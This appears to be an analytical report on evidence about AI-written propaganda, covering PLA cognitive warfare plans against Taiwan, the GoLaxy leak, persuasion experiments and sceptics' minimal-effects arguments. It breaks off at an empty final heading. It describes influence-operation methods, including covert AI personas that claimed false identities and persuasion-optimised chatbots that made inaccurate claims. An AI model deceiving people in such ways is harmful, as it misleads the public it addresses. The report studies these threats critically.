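# Does AI-generated propaganda persuade? The evidence and what it implies for Chinese military influence operations against Taiwan

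## What PLA cognitive domain operations are, and how persuasion is measured

The Chinese government claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, as its own territory, and uses many means short of war to sway the island's public. One is influence operations, which are organised efforts by a state or its agents to shape opinion or behaviour in another country, often with their origin hidden. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, calls the military version "cognitive domain operations". Since chatbots became able to write fluent text, governments and researchers have expected AI to make such operations more effective.

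It is hard to say whether AI-generated propaganda persuades people, because researchers have reached quite different answers. Josh Goldstein and colleagues found that people who read AI-written propaganda agreed with it far more often than people who had not read it, while Gregory Eady and colleagues found no measurable change in attitudes or votes among Americans exposed to Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign. Both results can be right, but understanding how requires knowing what the PLA wants from cognitive domain operations and what each kind of study measures.

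### What the PLA means by the term

The concept of cognitive domain operations rose to prominence in the PLA in the late 2010s, according to Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2024 testimony to a US congressional commission, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*. Before that, the PLA grouped most influence work under the "Three Warfares" of the mid-2000s: psychological, public opinion and legal warfare. Newer PLA writing divides war into physical, information and cognitive domains, where the cognitive domain covers the emotions, beliefs and reasoning behind people's decisions. The reasoning is that an enemy usually decides to give up before everything it owns is destroyed, so a side that could bring that decision forward would win with much less fighting.

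In this report, cognitive domain operations are operations that aim to affect how an adversary's public, troops and leaders perceive, decide and resist. There is no official definition, because the PLA's dictionary of military terms dates from 2011, before this vocabulary caught on. Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that the writers who call the cognitive domain the new focus of warfare do not yet speak for the PLA as a whole. Their concept is also broader than propaganda. Its four parts are "reading", "controlling", "resembling" and "strengthening" the brain, which include brain-inspired computers and the mental performance of China's own side.

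The PLA has four recurring aims: to change opinions (for instance, to win support for Beijing's position), to divide a society, to weaken its will to fight, and to slow or confuse its leaders' decisions. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Why Taiwan’s 2026 Local Elections Will be Key to PRC Cognitive Warfare* reproduces a similar list from Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's top intelligence agency. The Bureau's list leaves out the aim of slowing decisions and adds that of making Taiwan's allies less willing to help.

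Persuasion, in the strict sense, means only changing people's opinions. A persuasion effect is the difference in belief, attitude or vote between people who received a message and comparable people who did not. A campaign can divide a society without changing opinions, by making each camp hate the other more. Forty contradictory reports can take up an hour of a minister's time even if the minister believes none of them. A 2022 PLA article, translated by Beauchamp-Mustafaga, calls for automated accounts to carry out "information bombing" of an enemy's social network to drown it out, which doesn't require convincing anyone.

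Some analysts go further and treat belief as almost irrelevant. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* argues that cognitive warfare is distinctive because it doesn't necessarily aim to make the audience believe a given story. That may well be right, but the Institute's evidence is mostly the content of the posts, and a failed attempt to persuade could look much the same. PLA authors seem to take a more conventional view. Koichiro Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, found that military-theory essays in the *PLA Daily* from 2023 and 2024 discuss cognitive domain operations mainly as mass persuasion. More dramatic ideas, such as directly manipulating senior decision-makers, remain largely theoretical. So evidence about persuasion is relevant to the PLA's plans, though it can't settle every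 question about them.

### AI in the PLA's plans

PLA researchers started to pay attention to ChatGPT around March 2023, some months after its release. They were most interested in the prospect of large networks of social bots, which are accounts run by software, with their own personalities and political leanings and the ability to hold long conversations. They also wrote of "precision cognitive attacks", messages that software tailors to one person or a small group. But in February 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that there was "no direct evidence" of the PLA using generative AI for influence operations. He did see early use by other Chinese party and state bodies, and he thought the PLA could follow whenever it chose.

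Procurement requests are a step closer to use. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA issued to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. One was for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of fake samples, drawing on material in at least ten languages, that could swap faces in videos and generate whole scenes with voices. Another was for a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse targets. A third was for a platform to simulate how information spreads through online communities and how opinion shifts as it does. Most requests in the collection had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. The requests prove that the PLA was interested, but not that anyone delivered a working system, let alone that the PLA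 aimed one at Taiwan.

The Pentagon's December 2025 assessment is no more specific about the use of language models. In the passages quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*, officials call the models "useful" for tailoring synthetic content to influence operations, which describes the technology's capabilities rather than China's use of it. Officials also write that during military exercises in May and October 2024, China used accounts that impersonated Taiwanese citizens to exaggerate the PLA's strength and to spread the idea that the United States and Japan would not help. The quoted passage about those operations does not mention AI.

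### The GoLaxy documents

The most detailed evidence since then comes from a leak of 399 pages of internal papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University (not the Josh Goldstein of the experiment) received a link to the papers in April 2025 and later published them with his colleague Brett Benson. Their account, *The GoLaxy Documents*, presents the company as a state-aligned firm that deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale. The leaked papers describe a system called GoPro that collects social media data, picks out people to target, helps write content and posts it through fake accounts.

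Two of the papers link GoLaxy to the PLA. In a presentation script, the company claims that four kinds of customer have deployed parts of GoPro. Two are civilian: the State Council's Hong Kong and Macao office and the Ministry of State Security. The other two are military: the intelligence bureau of the Joint Staff and front-line units of the Strategic Support Force, which ran Base 311, the only PLA unit known to specialise in influence operations. A separate project proposal uses the PLA's own term, "cognitive domain operations", with the word for "operations" shortened to "ZZ", and offers a map of the cognitive domain fit for combat readiness.

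But the script is a pitch to leaders of the Academy for their support. In a companion script, the speakers complain that they have no national project or funding behind them and hope for closer work with military and security bodies. They therefore had a reason to exaggerate. Still, inventing named security customers would have been rash in front of officials who could probably check, and *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026) points out that many firms in this industry openly list military clients. The claim is plausible, but it rests on the company's word, and Ohlberg adds that outsiders know little about what military units buy. "Deployed" could also mean something quite modest, such as monitoring and analysis, which GoLaxy lists among its services alongside the steering of opinion.

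Some pages of the papers point to actual use, and others only to plans. In one speech, GoLaxy claims hundreds of humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram, and calls this the first step of a long march. The speech describes events such as Hong Kong's national security law as recent, which dates it to about 2020, well before ChatGPT, so the writing aids it mentions belong to an older generation of AI. A more relevant weekly report on Taiwan, dated 1 December 2023, counts 634,448 posts and reactions in a week of Taiwan's presidential campaign. It advises mobilising an online army to counter the charge that the opposition Kuomintang was selling out Taiwan. Such advice six weeks before a vote is serious, but the report doesn't show that anyone followed it. Other papers on Taiwan, described by the Taipei Times (2026), include about 23 million household registration records and a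 project for "at least 100" virtual characters speaking Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. Round minimums like that look more like contract specifications than a count of results.

Readers of the papers disagree about how far GoLaxy's operations had progressed. In an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* also reports that the personas were operating in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but notes that the company denied everything. An unnamed Taiwanese security official told the Taipei Times in September 2025 that GoLaxy was affiliated with the PLA and that its work had contributed to fakes during the 2024 elections, but the article gives no evidence for either claim. Ohlberg, who is more cautious, reports that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage, that fully automatic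 systems still seemed to be in testing, and that the firm had trouble creating personas on Facebook. Her reading fits the papers better, since they show a company with real tools for watching Taiwan and some bot accounts, but not the PLA running an AI-written campaign there.

### Counting activity

Taiwan's government is certain that China is already using AI on a large scale. In spring 2026 the National Security Bureau reported to legislators that it had counted about 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages, and it attributed the messages to generative AI (Huang and Shan, *China ready to interfere in local elections*, 2026). The Bureau's count for the first nine months of the year exceeded 2.5 million items, about 48 per cent more than a year earlier (AsiaOne, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*, 2026). Beijing has denied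 spreading disinformation.

These numbers measure activity attributed to China in general rather than to the PLA. They can rise because China posts more or because the Bureau looks harder, and they don't measure whether any voters changed their minds. Before the November 2026 local elections, for example, Taiwanese officials flagged nearly 2,700 accounts on Threads, a text-based platform, to its owner Meta. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reports a Meta spokesperson's reply that none of them had posted about the election and that most had no followers. Accounts with no followers raise the count but probably have almost no effect on anyone's opinions.

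The same officials also reported that about 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, which drew 2.35 million interactions, such as comments and shares. That is roughly 1,100 per video, so many accounts did see them. But an interaction can be an angry reply or come from another fake account.

### From message to behaviour

A message has to get through several steps before it changes what anyone does. Someone produces it. It then has to appear in front of a person (exposure), the person has to read or watch it (attention), come to think differently (belief), and finally act on the new belief (behaviour). If one treats the steps after production as shares, the result is a product:

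share of people who act differently = share exposed × share of those who pay attention × persuasion effect among them × share of the persuaded who act on it

Suppose a hypothetical campaign targets 10 million voters and 2 per cent of them, or 200,000, see its posts. A quarter of those, or 50,000, read them. Reading raises agreement by 20 percentage points, so 10,000 people change their minds, and if one in ten of them votes differently, the campaign has moved 1,000 votes. A researcher who studied only the readers would report a large effect, even though the effect on the election would be too small to detect. This calculation is crude because it ignores people passing a story on and assumes that readers are typical voters, when often they already agreed with the message. But it shows that using AI to produce messages more cheaply helps the campaign only if more or better messages raise one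 of these shares.

Each kind of study tests different steps in this chain. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign some respondents to read a message and then compare their answers with everyone else's. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute the difference in their answers to the message. This is the cleanest test of the step from attention to belief. But the researchers supply the exposure and much of the attention themselves, and usually ask their questions minutes later, so they learn little about who would have seen the message in ordinary life or whether it would change votes.

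An observational study compares people who are more exposed to propaganda with people who are less exposed, based on what they actually saw or where they get their news. Unlike a survey experiment, it can test real exposure directly, but people choose what they look at. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies disinformation, found in a phone survey that people who got their information from influencers and fan pages tended to agree more with China's narratives. The influencers may have persuaded them, or they may have followed influencers who shared views they already held. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which reports this finding, acknowledges that the survey cannot establish causation. A finding of no relationship also needs careful interpretation, because a small study can easily miss a small effect.

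Field experiments come closest to measuring the whole process from exposure to behaviour. Researchers randomly choose which households or districts get a leaflet, an advert or a visit during a real campaign, and later compare turnout or votes. The comparison rightly includes people who throw the leaflet away. But no ethics board would let researchers test covert Chinese propaganda on randomly chosen voters. The experiments therefore use ordinary campaign messages, mostly from senders who identify themselves, and applying the results to a fake account's video requires further argument.

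Researchers can use the same methods to study some of the PLA's other aims by asking different questions, such as how much people dislike the other political camp or whether they would fight in an invasion. The aim of slowing a government's decisions is much harder to test this way, because Taiwan has only one cabinet, with no control group to compare it to.

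## The case that AI-written propaganda persuades

The best-known test of AI-written propaganda took place in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, could match the work of real propagandists. They started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. For each topic, they used GPT-3 to generate three new articles, giving it one or two sentences with the original's main point and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as models of style. They discarded outputs only for being too short or too long.

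They then summed up each original's thesis in one sentence. One thesis was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Another was that the United States had invented reports of Syrian chemical weapons to justify attacking an air base. Each of 8,221 US adults rated four of the six theses without reading anything on the topic, then read articles on the other two topics and rated those theses.

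| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the thesis |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all outputs | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus those that missed the thesis | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Edited prompts, best of three outputs per topic | 52.7% |

The original propaganda raised agreement by 23 percentage points and GPT-3's versions raised it by 19, with similar effects across partisan and demographic groups. When a person read GPT-3's 18 articles and dropped the two that never made the intended claim, most of the gap closed and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. Editing the prompts worked about as well. One fluent speaker could do this with little effort by correcting the English in the example articles and stating the thesis plainly.

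The 52.7 per cent figure is less trustworthy because the researchers chose the "best" article on each topic by how much agreement it produced, then reported that same agreement as the result. Suppose 400 people read each article and the three articles on a topic are equally persuasive. Their scores would still differ by chance, and the highest would be about two points too high on average. Chance could therefore explain perhaps a third of the increase from 46.4 to 52.7. The rest may be real, since some articles did clearly worse than others, and a propagandist could achieve that part of the gain by testing drafts on a small panel first.

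### What agreement meant

A bigger worry is that people may have ticked "agree" without being persuaded. Stafford raises this doubt in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a newsletter review that shares the paper's title, though he praises the experiment's rigour. Someone who has just read that the Saudis will help pay for the wall, and knows nothing else about it, might reasonably agree that they might, without giving up an old belief or forming a lasting new one.

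The paper's numbers partly support this. Dropping two articles out of 18 raised the average by 2.1 points, so those two must have scored roughly 19 points below GPT-3's other articles on the same topics, which is about the size of the whole persuasion effect. An article on the right subject that left out the claim seems to have had almost no effect, which suggests that respondents were mostly reacting to a plain statement of the claim. That would also explain why GPT-3 and the professionals scored so similarly. Only 38.7 per cent of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, a smaller share than agreed with it.

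Like other survey experiments, this one told participants what to read, questioned them immediately afterwards and did not observe their behaviour. Its topics were also fairly obscure. Few Americans have a settled view on who wants Syria's oil region, and it is easier to give people a first opinion than to change one they have held for years. But AI-written messages can also persuade people on familiar issues. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that they shifted attitudes on polarised American questions such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

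Goldstein and colleagues think their estimate may be a lower bound on how persuasive language models can be relative to human propagandists, for two reasons. Language models were improving quickly, and GPT-3 was already out of date when the paper appeared. Their experiment also tested a single article, whereas a propagandist with AI could show a reader many articles making the same point in different words, which would look more like independent opinion and be harder to detect. Language models have since kept improving, as the first reason assumed. The second reason is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a tenth article might add very little to the effect of the first article. Neither reason makes 19 points a lower bound on propaganda's effect outside a survey, where most people would never open the article.

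### DC Weekly

A test soon came from a real campaign, a Russian influence operation that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023. Its site DC Weekly posed as a Washington news outlet with invented journalists. Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied stories almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and Russia's state broadcaster RT, but after that date the stories had new wording. One story from the first day of the change still carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and later ones included stray notes about the slant the model was supposed to take, such as favouring Republicans and Trump.

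Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. They found that daily output rose 2.4-fold after the site adopted AI, compared with the busier part of the earlier period. The site had published less in the two months just before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated AI's effect. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The operators could now take a neutral story from a mainstream outlet, or a Russian-language one, and have the model add the cynicism they wanted. They also used AI to score stories for importance, presumably to choose which ones to run. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed at the site in the same week, but the leaked prompts make AI the obvious explanation.

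To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' theses. The older articles were slightly but not significantly more persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible either way. With 880 people, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness, and its agreement question has the same weakness as Goldstein's. Still, professional partisan writers wrote the older articles, so roughly matching them is a respectable result for a model that produced far more text.

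Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read the site, but they report that tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. That story was one of about a dozen carefully crafted fictions, however, and the rewritten news mostly served to make the site look like a newspaper. AI may therefore have helped this campaign more by disguising the site than by making persuasive arguments. The practice has continued. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) identifies leaked prompts and repetitive text in French articles attributed to Storm-1516, a Russian propaganda network, and concludes that the text most likely came from a model in Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3 family.

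### Newer models, in conversation

Since GPT-3, researchers have turned to studying chatbots that argue back, which are closer to the talkative social bots that PLA writers hope for. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with nearly 77,000 responses, British adults chatted with one of 19 models that the researchers had told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

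A typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, or about a tenth of the length of the opinion scale, and the best version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, moved it by almost 12. These figures aren't directly comparable with Goldstein's 19 points, which counted people who agreed. A 200-word message from the same kind of model, which participants only read, moved opinion by about 7 points. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading, depending on the model, though text alone produced most of the effect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the much larger British experiments are better evidence on this point.

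The chatbots' persuasiveness came mostly from the amount of information they supplied. Chatbots told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive, and they also did better than those told to use storytelling or appeal to a person's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, and Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from it. This weakens the case for the "precision cognitive attacks" that some PLA writers hope for, although neither team tested tailoring based on the kind of dossier that an intelligence service might hold on a person.

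Model size mattered less than what developers did after the basic training. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that can run on a laptop and had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model then picked the reply it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. They conclude that actors with few resources could build persuasive systems. That is probably right, but the second model was itself a specially trained GPT-4o, so much of the skill still came from a leading company.

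The models' claims were often inaccurate. The team's checks rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate overall, but only 62 per cent for the newer GPT-4o when researchers told it to concentrate on information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the combinations designed for maximum persuasion, which moved opinion by about 16 points, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Propagandists seem to gain from making more claims, though doing so also produces more errors.

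### Voters and actions

Chatbots can also change people's views of political candidates. In the late summer of 2024, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. People whose bot supported the candidate they opposed warmed to that candidate by about 2 to 4 points out of 100. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that similar conversations before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points. The American shift was probably smaller because hardly any Americans were still undecided about Trump. At its largest, it was still about four times the effect of video adverts in the previous two presidential elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

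The conversations warmed participants' feelings toward candidates but seldom changed how they planned to vote. In all three countries, the bots for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. It is unclear how this affected the results, since forewarned people may resist more, but study volunteers may also listen more patiently than voters who suspect a trick.

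*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots can change what people do. Chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their own name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, these conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The results show that AI can persuade people to act, at least when the action takes little effort and researchers have paid them to take part.

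But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects had no detectable correlation. Information shifted attitudes, mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the gain in signatures came mainly from people who already did. An influence operation could therefore get people to act without converting anybody, by finding and prompting those who already agree. For the same reason, Goldstein's figures, or any other measure of agreement, shouldn't be read as a forecast of behaviour.

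### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study of British adults, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The American voters' shifts also weakened over a month but did not disappear. These effects lasted longer than a critic like Stafford would have predicted, because people who had merely gone along with the questionnaire would have little reason to do so again weeks later.

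*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage vanished when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which again suggests that volume was the cause. In a longer follow-up, five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

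A two-point effect most of a year after a single conversation is still remarkable. But an operation trying to influence an election would need to reach people shortly before the vote or reach them repeatedly. The typical conversation in these experiments lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers.

### Whether suspicion protects people

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested whether Americans are less persuaded by a chatbot when they are told it is Chinese. In April 2026, 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds. Half read that it was "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and half that it was "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, and it always argued against the participant's own view. Attitudes moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The label made no significant difference, even though participants started out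 with less trust in the Chinese model's honesty and goodwill, though not in its competence.

The study was too small to rule out a slight label effect, and it had no group that skipped the debate, so some of the 10 points may not be persuasion. The topics are a more important limitation, because participants discussed government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, and on neither did the chatbot argue for anything that Beijing obviously wants. The introduction also praised the model as state-of-the-art and named a company rather than a government. A Chinese chatbot that told Taiwanese voters to welcome unification would have a much harder time persuading them, and this experiment did not measure how much harder.

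Warnings about motive do seem to have some effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model had been trained on sources biased towards the party they opposed. The stronger version of this warning, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, cut the change in belief by 28 per cent. Among people who had held the mistaken belief strongly, the share who gave it up entirely fell from 34 to 22 per cent. In the transcripts, warned participants wrote more and argued back more.

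The two results are consistent if people care less about where an adviser comes from than about whether it is working against them. But most of the persuasion survived the warning, so a government that exposes the source of a campaign can expect to protect its public only modestly, and it has to give the warning before people see the message.

### The Reddit experiment

In all the conversation experiments so far, people knew they were talking to a machine. Influence operations hide that. The closest thing to a test of hidden AI persuaders is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers should not have run. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used undisclosed AI accounts to post 1,532 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. For some comments, the researchers used other language models to infer a user's gender,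 age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, then tailored the reply to that user.

The forum's users had not consented to the study. The accounts claimed false identities and personal histories, including trauma, and the researchers told the moderators only after they had finished. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", the platform banned the accounts, and the paper was never published in full. The comments survive in an archive, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the tactics used in them.

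They found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed some identity in the first person. About 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, which an AI doesn't have, and 75 per cent to outside sources such as studies or laws. Human users relied on such claims to authority far less, judging by earlier research on the forum. A covert persona can thus offer apparent first-hand testimony, which the chatbots in the survey experiments lacked.

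It is harder to say whether the comments persuaded people. Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their mind, and publicly reported totals for the accounts range from 6 to 12 each. So some users did say that an AI-written comment had changed their view, though they didn't know an AI had written it. But Jaidka and Ahmed did not estimate a persuasion effect, and the archive doesn't include human replies to the same posts for comparison. The audience was also unusually easy to persuade, since everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked strangers to try to change their mind.

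## The case that foreign influence campaigns change few minds

People who come across foreign propaganda on social media have usually not sought it out, and most see very little of it. The best evidence comes from the 2016 US presidential election, when staff of the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, posed as Americans on social media. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, followed 1,496 American Twitter users during the election campaign. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them three times between April and late October, then asked after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers also retrieved 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and identified those from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns.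 They could therefore tell what might have appeared in a person's feed, but not what the person looked at.

### Who saw the Russian posts

Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds in the eight months before the election, but exposure was highly concentrated. In their sample, 1 per cent of users (only 15 people) accounted for 70 per cent of all exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent.

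In the last month, when the Agency was most active, users had an average of about 4 Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. A few heavy recipients raised the Russian average, and the median user had no Russian posts.

The posts also went mostly to people who probably favoured Donald Trump already. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. Most of the posts reached users because an ordinary account they followed had retweeted them. The Agency did therefore get real Americans to spread its material, but it seems they spread it mainly to people on the same side.

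### What the null result rules out

The researchers tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more over the campaign. They asked people about their ideology, their views on eight issues, including the border wall and tariffs on China, and where each candidate stood, to see whether they had come to view the candidates as further apart. The estimated relationships were close to zero, about 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for the perceived gap between candidates. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and social scientists usually call 0.2 a small effect. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the data ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

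The polarisation result is only partly relevant to the PLA's aim of dividing a society, because the study did not measure how much voters hated the other camp.

Eady and colleagues used their model to estimate how the same people would have voted with no Russian posts in their feeds. The posts were associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump, though the data are reasonably compatible with anything from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78 (the 90 per cent interval). That range excludes a swing of several points towards Trump among Twitter users, but not a swing of half a point.

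Half a point can matter in a close election. Trump won Wisconsin, one of the three states that decided the result, by only 0.77 points. The paper puts the effect on Twitter users below 0.7 points in 95 per cent of simulations, but its printed interval reaches 0.78, so the study can't exclude an effect on them near Wisconsin's margin. The effect on the whole electorate would have been smaller, because only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If 0.78 per cent of Twitter users had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump and nobody else had changed, the overall margin would have moved by about a third of a point, since each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If the shift was the same everywhere, it could have tipped Michigan, which Trump won by about 0.2 points, but not Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, and Michigan alone would not have made Clinton president.

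The study is observational, so it can't firmly establish cause and effect. It compares people with their own earlier answers, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as education, but not of things that changed during the campaign. Someone warming to Trump might have started following pro-Trump accounts and so received more Russian posts, which would make the posts look more persuasive than they were. The bias could also run the other way, since strong Republicans had little room to move towards Trump. The study also covers only Twitter posts, leaving out Facebook and the Russian hacking allegedly used to expose damaging material about Trump's opponents.

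The result is more believable because it matches a large body of randomised research on ordinary campaigning. Political scientists use the term "minimal effects" for the finding that campaign messages change few votes in high-profile elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a 2017 analysis in which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on American general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine new experiments, which again averaged zero. Another team removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on feelings towards the candidates. American campaigns spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 elections and knew their voters well, but still struggled to move them, so a few Russian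 posts a day are unlikely to have done much better.

### Second-order effects

A campaign can fail to persuade and still do damage. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia may have had its largest effect "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". They call this a second-order effect, one that comes from a country's reaction to the interference rather than from the messages. They argue that talk of Russian interference led many Americans to doubt that Trump had won fairly, weakening trust in elections, and that people with less trust may have been readier to believe claims of fraud in 2020.

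The researchers did not test any of these steps, and it would be hard to separate the trolls' role in them from that of the hacking, the official investigations and American politicians. Still, the idea is plausible. If it is right, officials in a targeted country who exaggerate a campaign's power may help it succeed.

### Why strangers rarely persuade

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at France's national research centre, CNRS, argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that mass persuasion usually fails because people are much less gullible than most of us think. If anything, he argues, they are too hard to influence.

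Mercier set out the evolutionary part of the argument in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average, because listeners who were mostly harmed by it would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees, who have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a person who points to where something is. Humans came to rely on one another's words because they could check them. Mercier calls this ability "open vigilance". People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the source is competent and means well.

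People online often can't tell where a claim comes from or argue with whoever made it, so Mercier thinks they sensibly ignore most of what conflicts with their views. This also leads them to reject true claims. Nearly everyone who believes a conspiracy theory has heard the correct version and dismissed it.

Mercier applied this to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), written with the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay. They argue that demand limits the spread of misinformation far more than supply does. False stories are already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user reads very few. The people who read many tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they can already find all they want. AI does not give people more time to read, so extra stories mostly go unread.

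Skeptics also expect better quality to make little difference. Propagandists have had Photoshop for decades but often don't use it, because a real photograph with a false caption is enough. People also see far more reliable news than misinformation, so AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to offset the difference. The evidence suggests that personalising messages adds little, and AI does not make it cheaper to reach the right person.

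The argument about demand is convincing for fake news, but propaganda is a wider category. A cheerful video about Chinese trains may contain nothing false, so counts of misinformation would leave it out. The three also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive news media. This limitation matters less for Taiwan than for many other places.

### A worked example of exposure

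The sceptics stress reach because even a persuasive article changes few minds if few people read it. In Goldstein's experiment, GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points. If 1 per cent of an electorate, a figure chosen only for illustration, read an equally persuasive article, agreement across the whole electorate would rise by 0.01 × 19.1, or 0.19 points. The table compares three ways a propagandist could increase that effect.

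| Campaign | Share who read | Effect on readers | Rise in overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 19.1 points | 0.19 points |
| Ten times as many articles, same readers | 1% | 19.1 points | 0.19 points |
| Articles as persuasive as the human originals | 1% | 23.0 points | 0.23 points |
| Twice as many readers | 2% | 19.1 points | 0.38 points |

More output helps only if it reaches new readers. The second row assumes that a tenth article adds nothing for someone who has read nine, which probably underestimates the effect a little. The other rows overestimate the effect if many readers already agreed, as the strong Republicans in Eady's study probably did. DC Weekly, which more than doubled its output with AI, may therefore have gained a great deal or almost nothing, depending on who read it.

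### Whether the sceptics have changed their view

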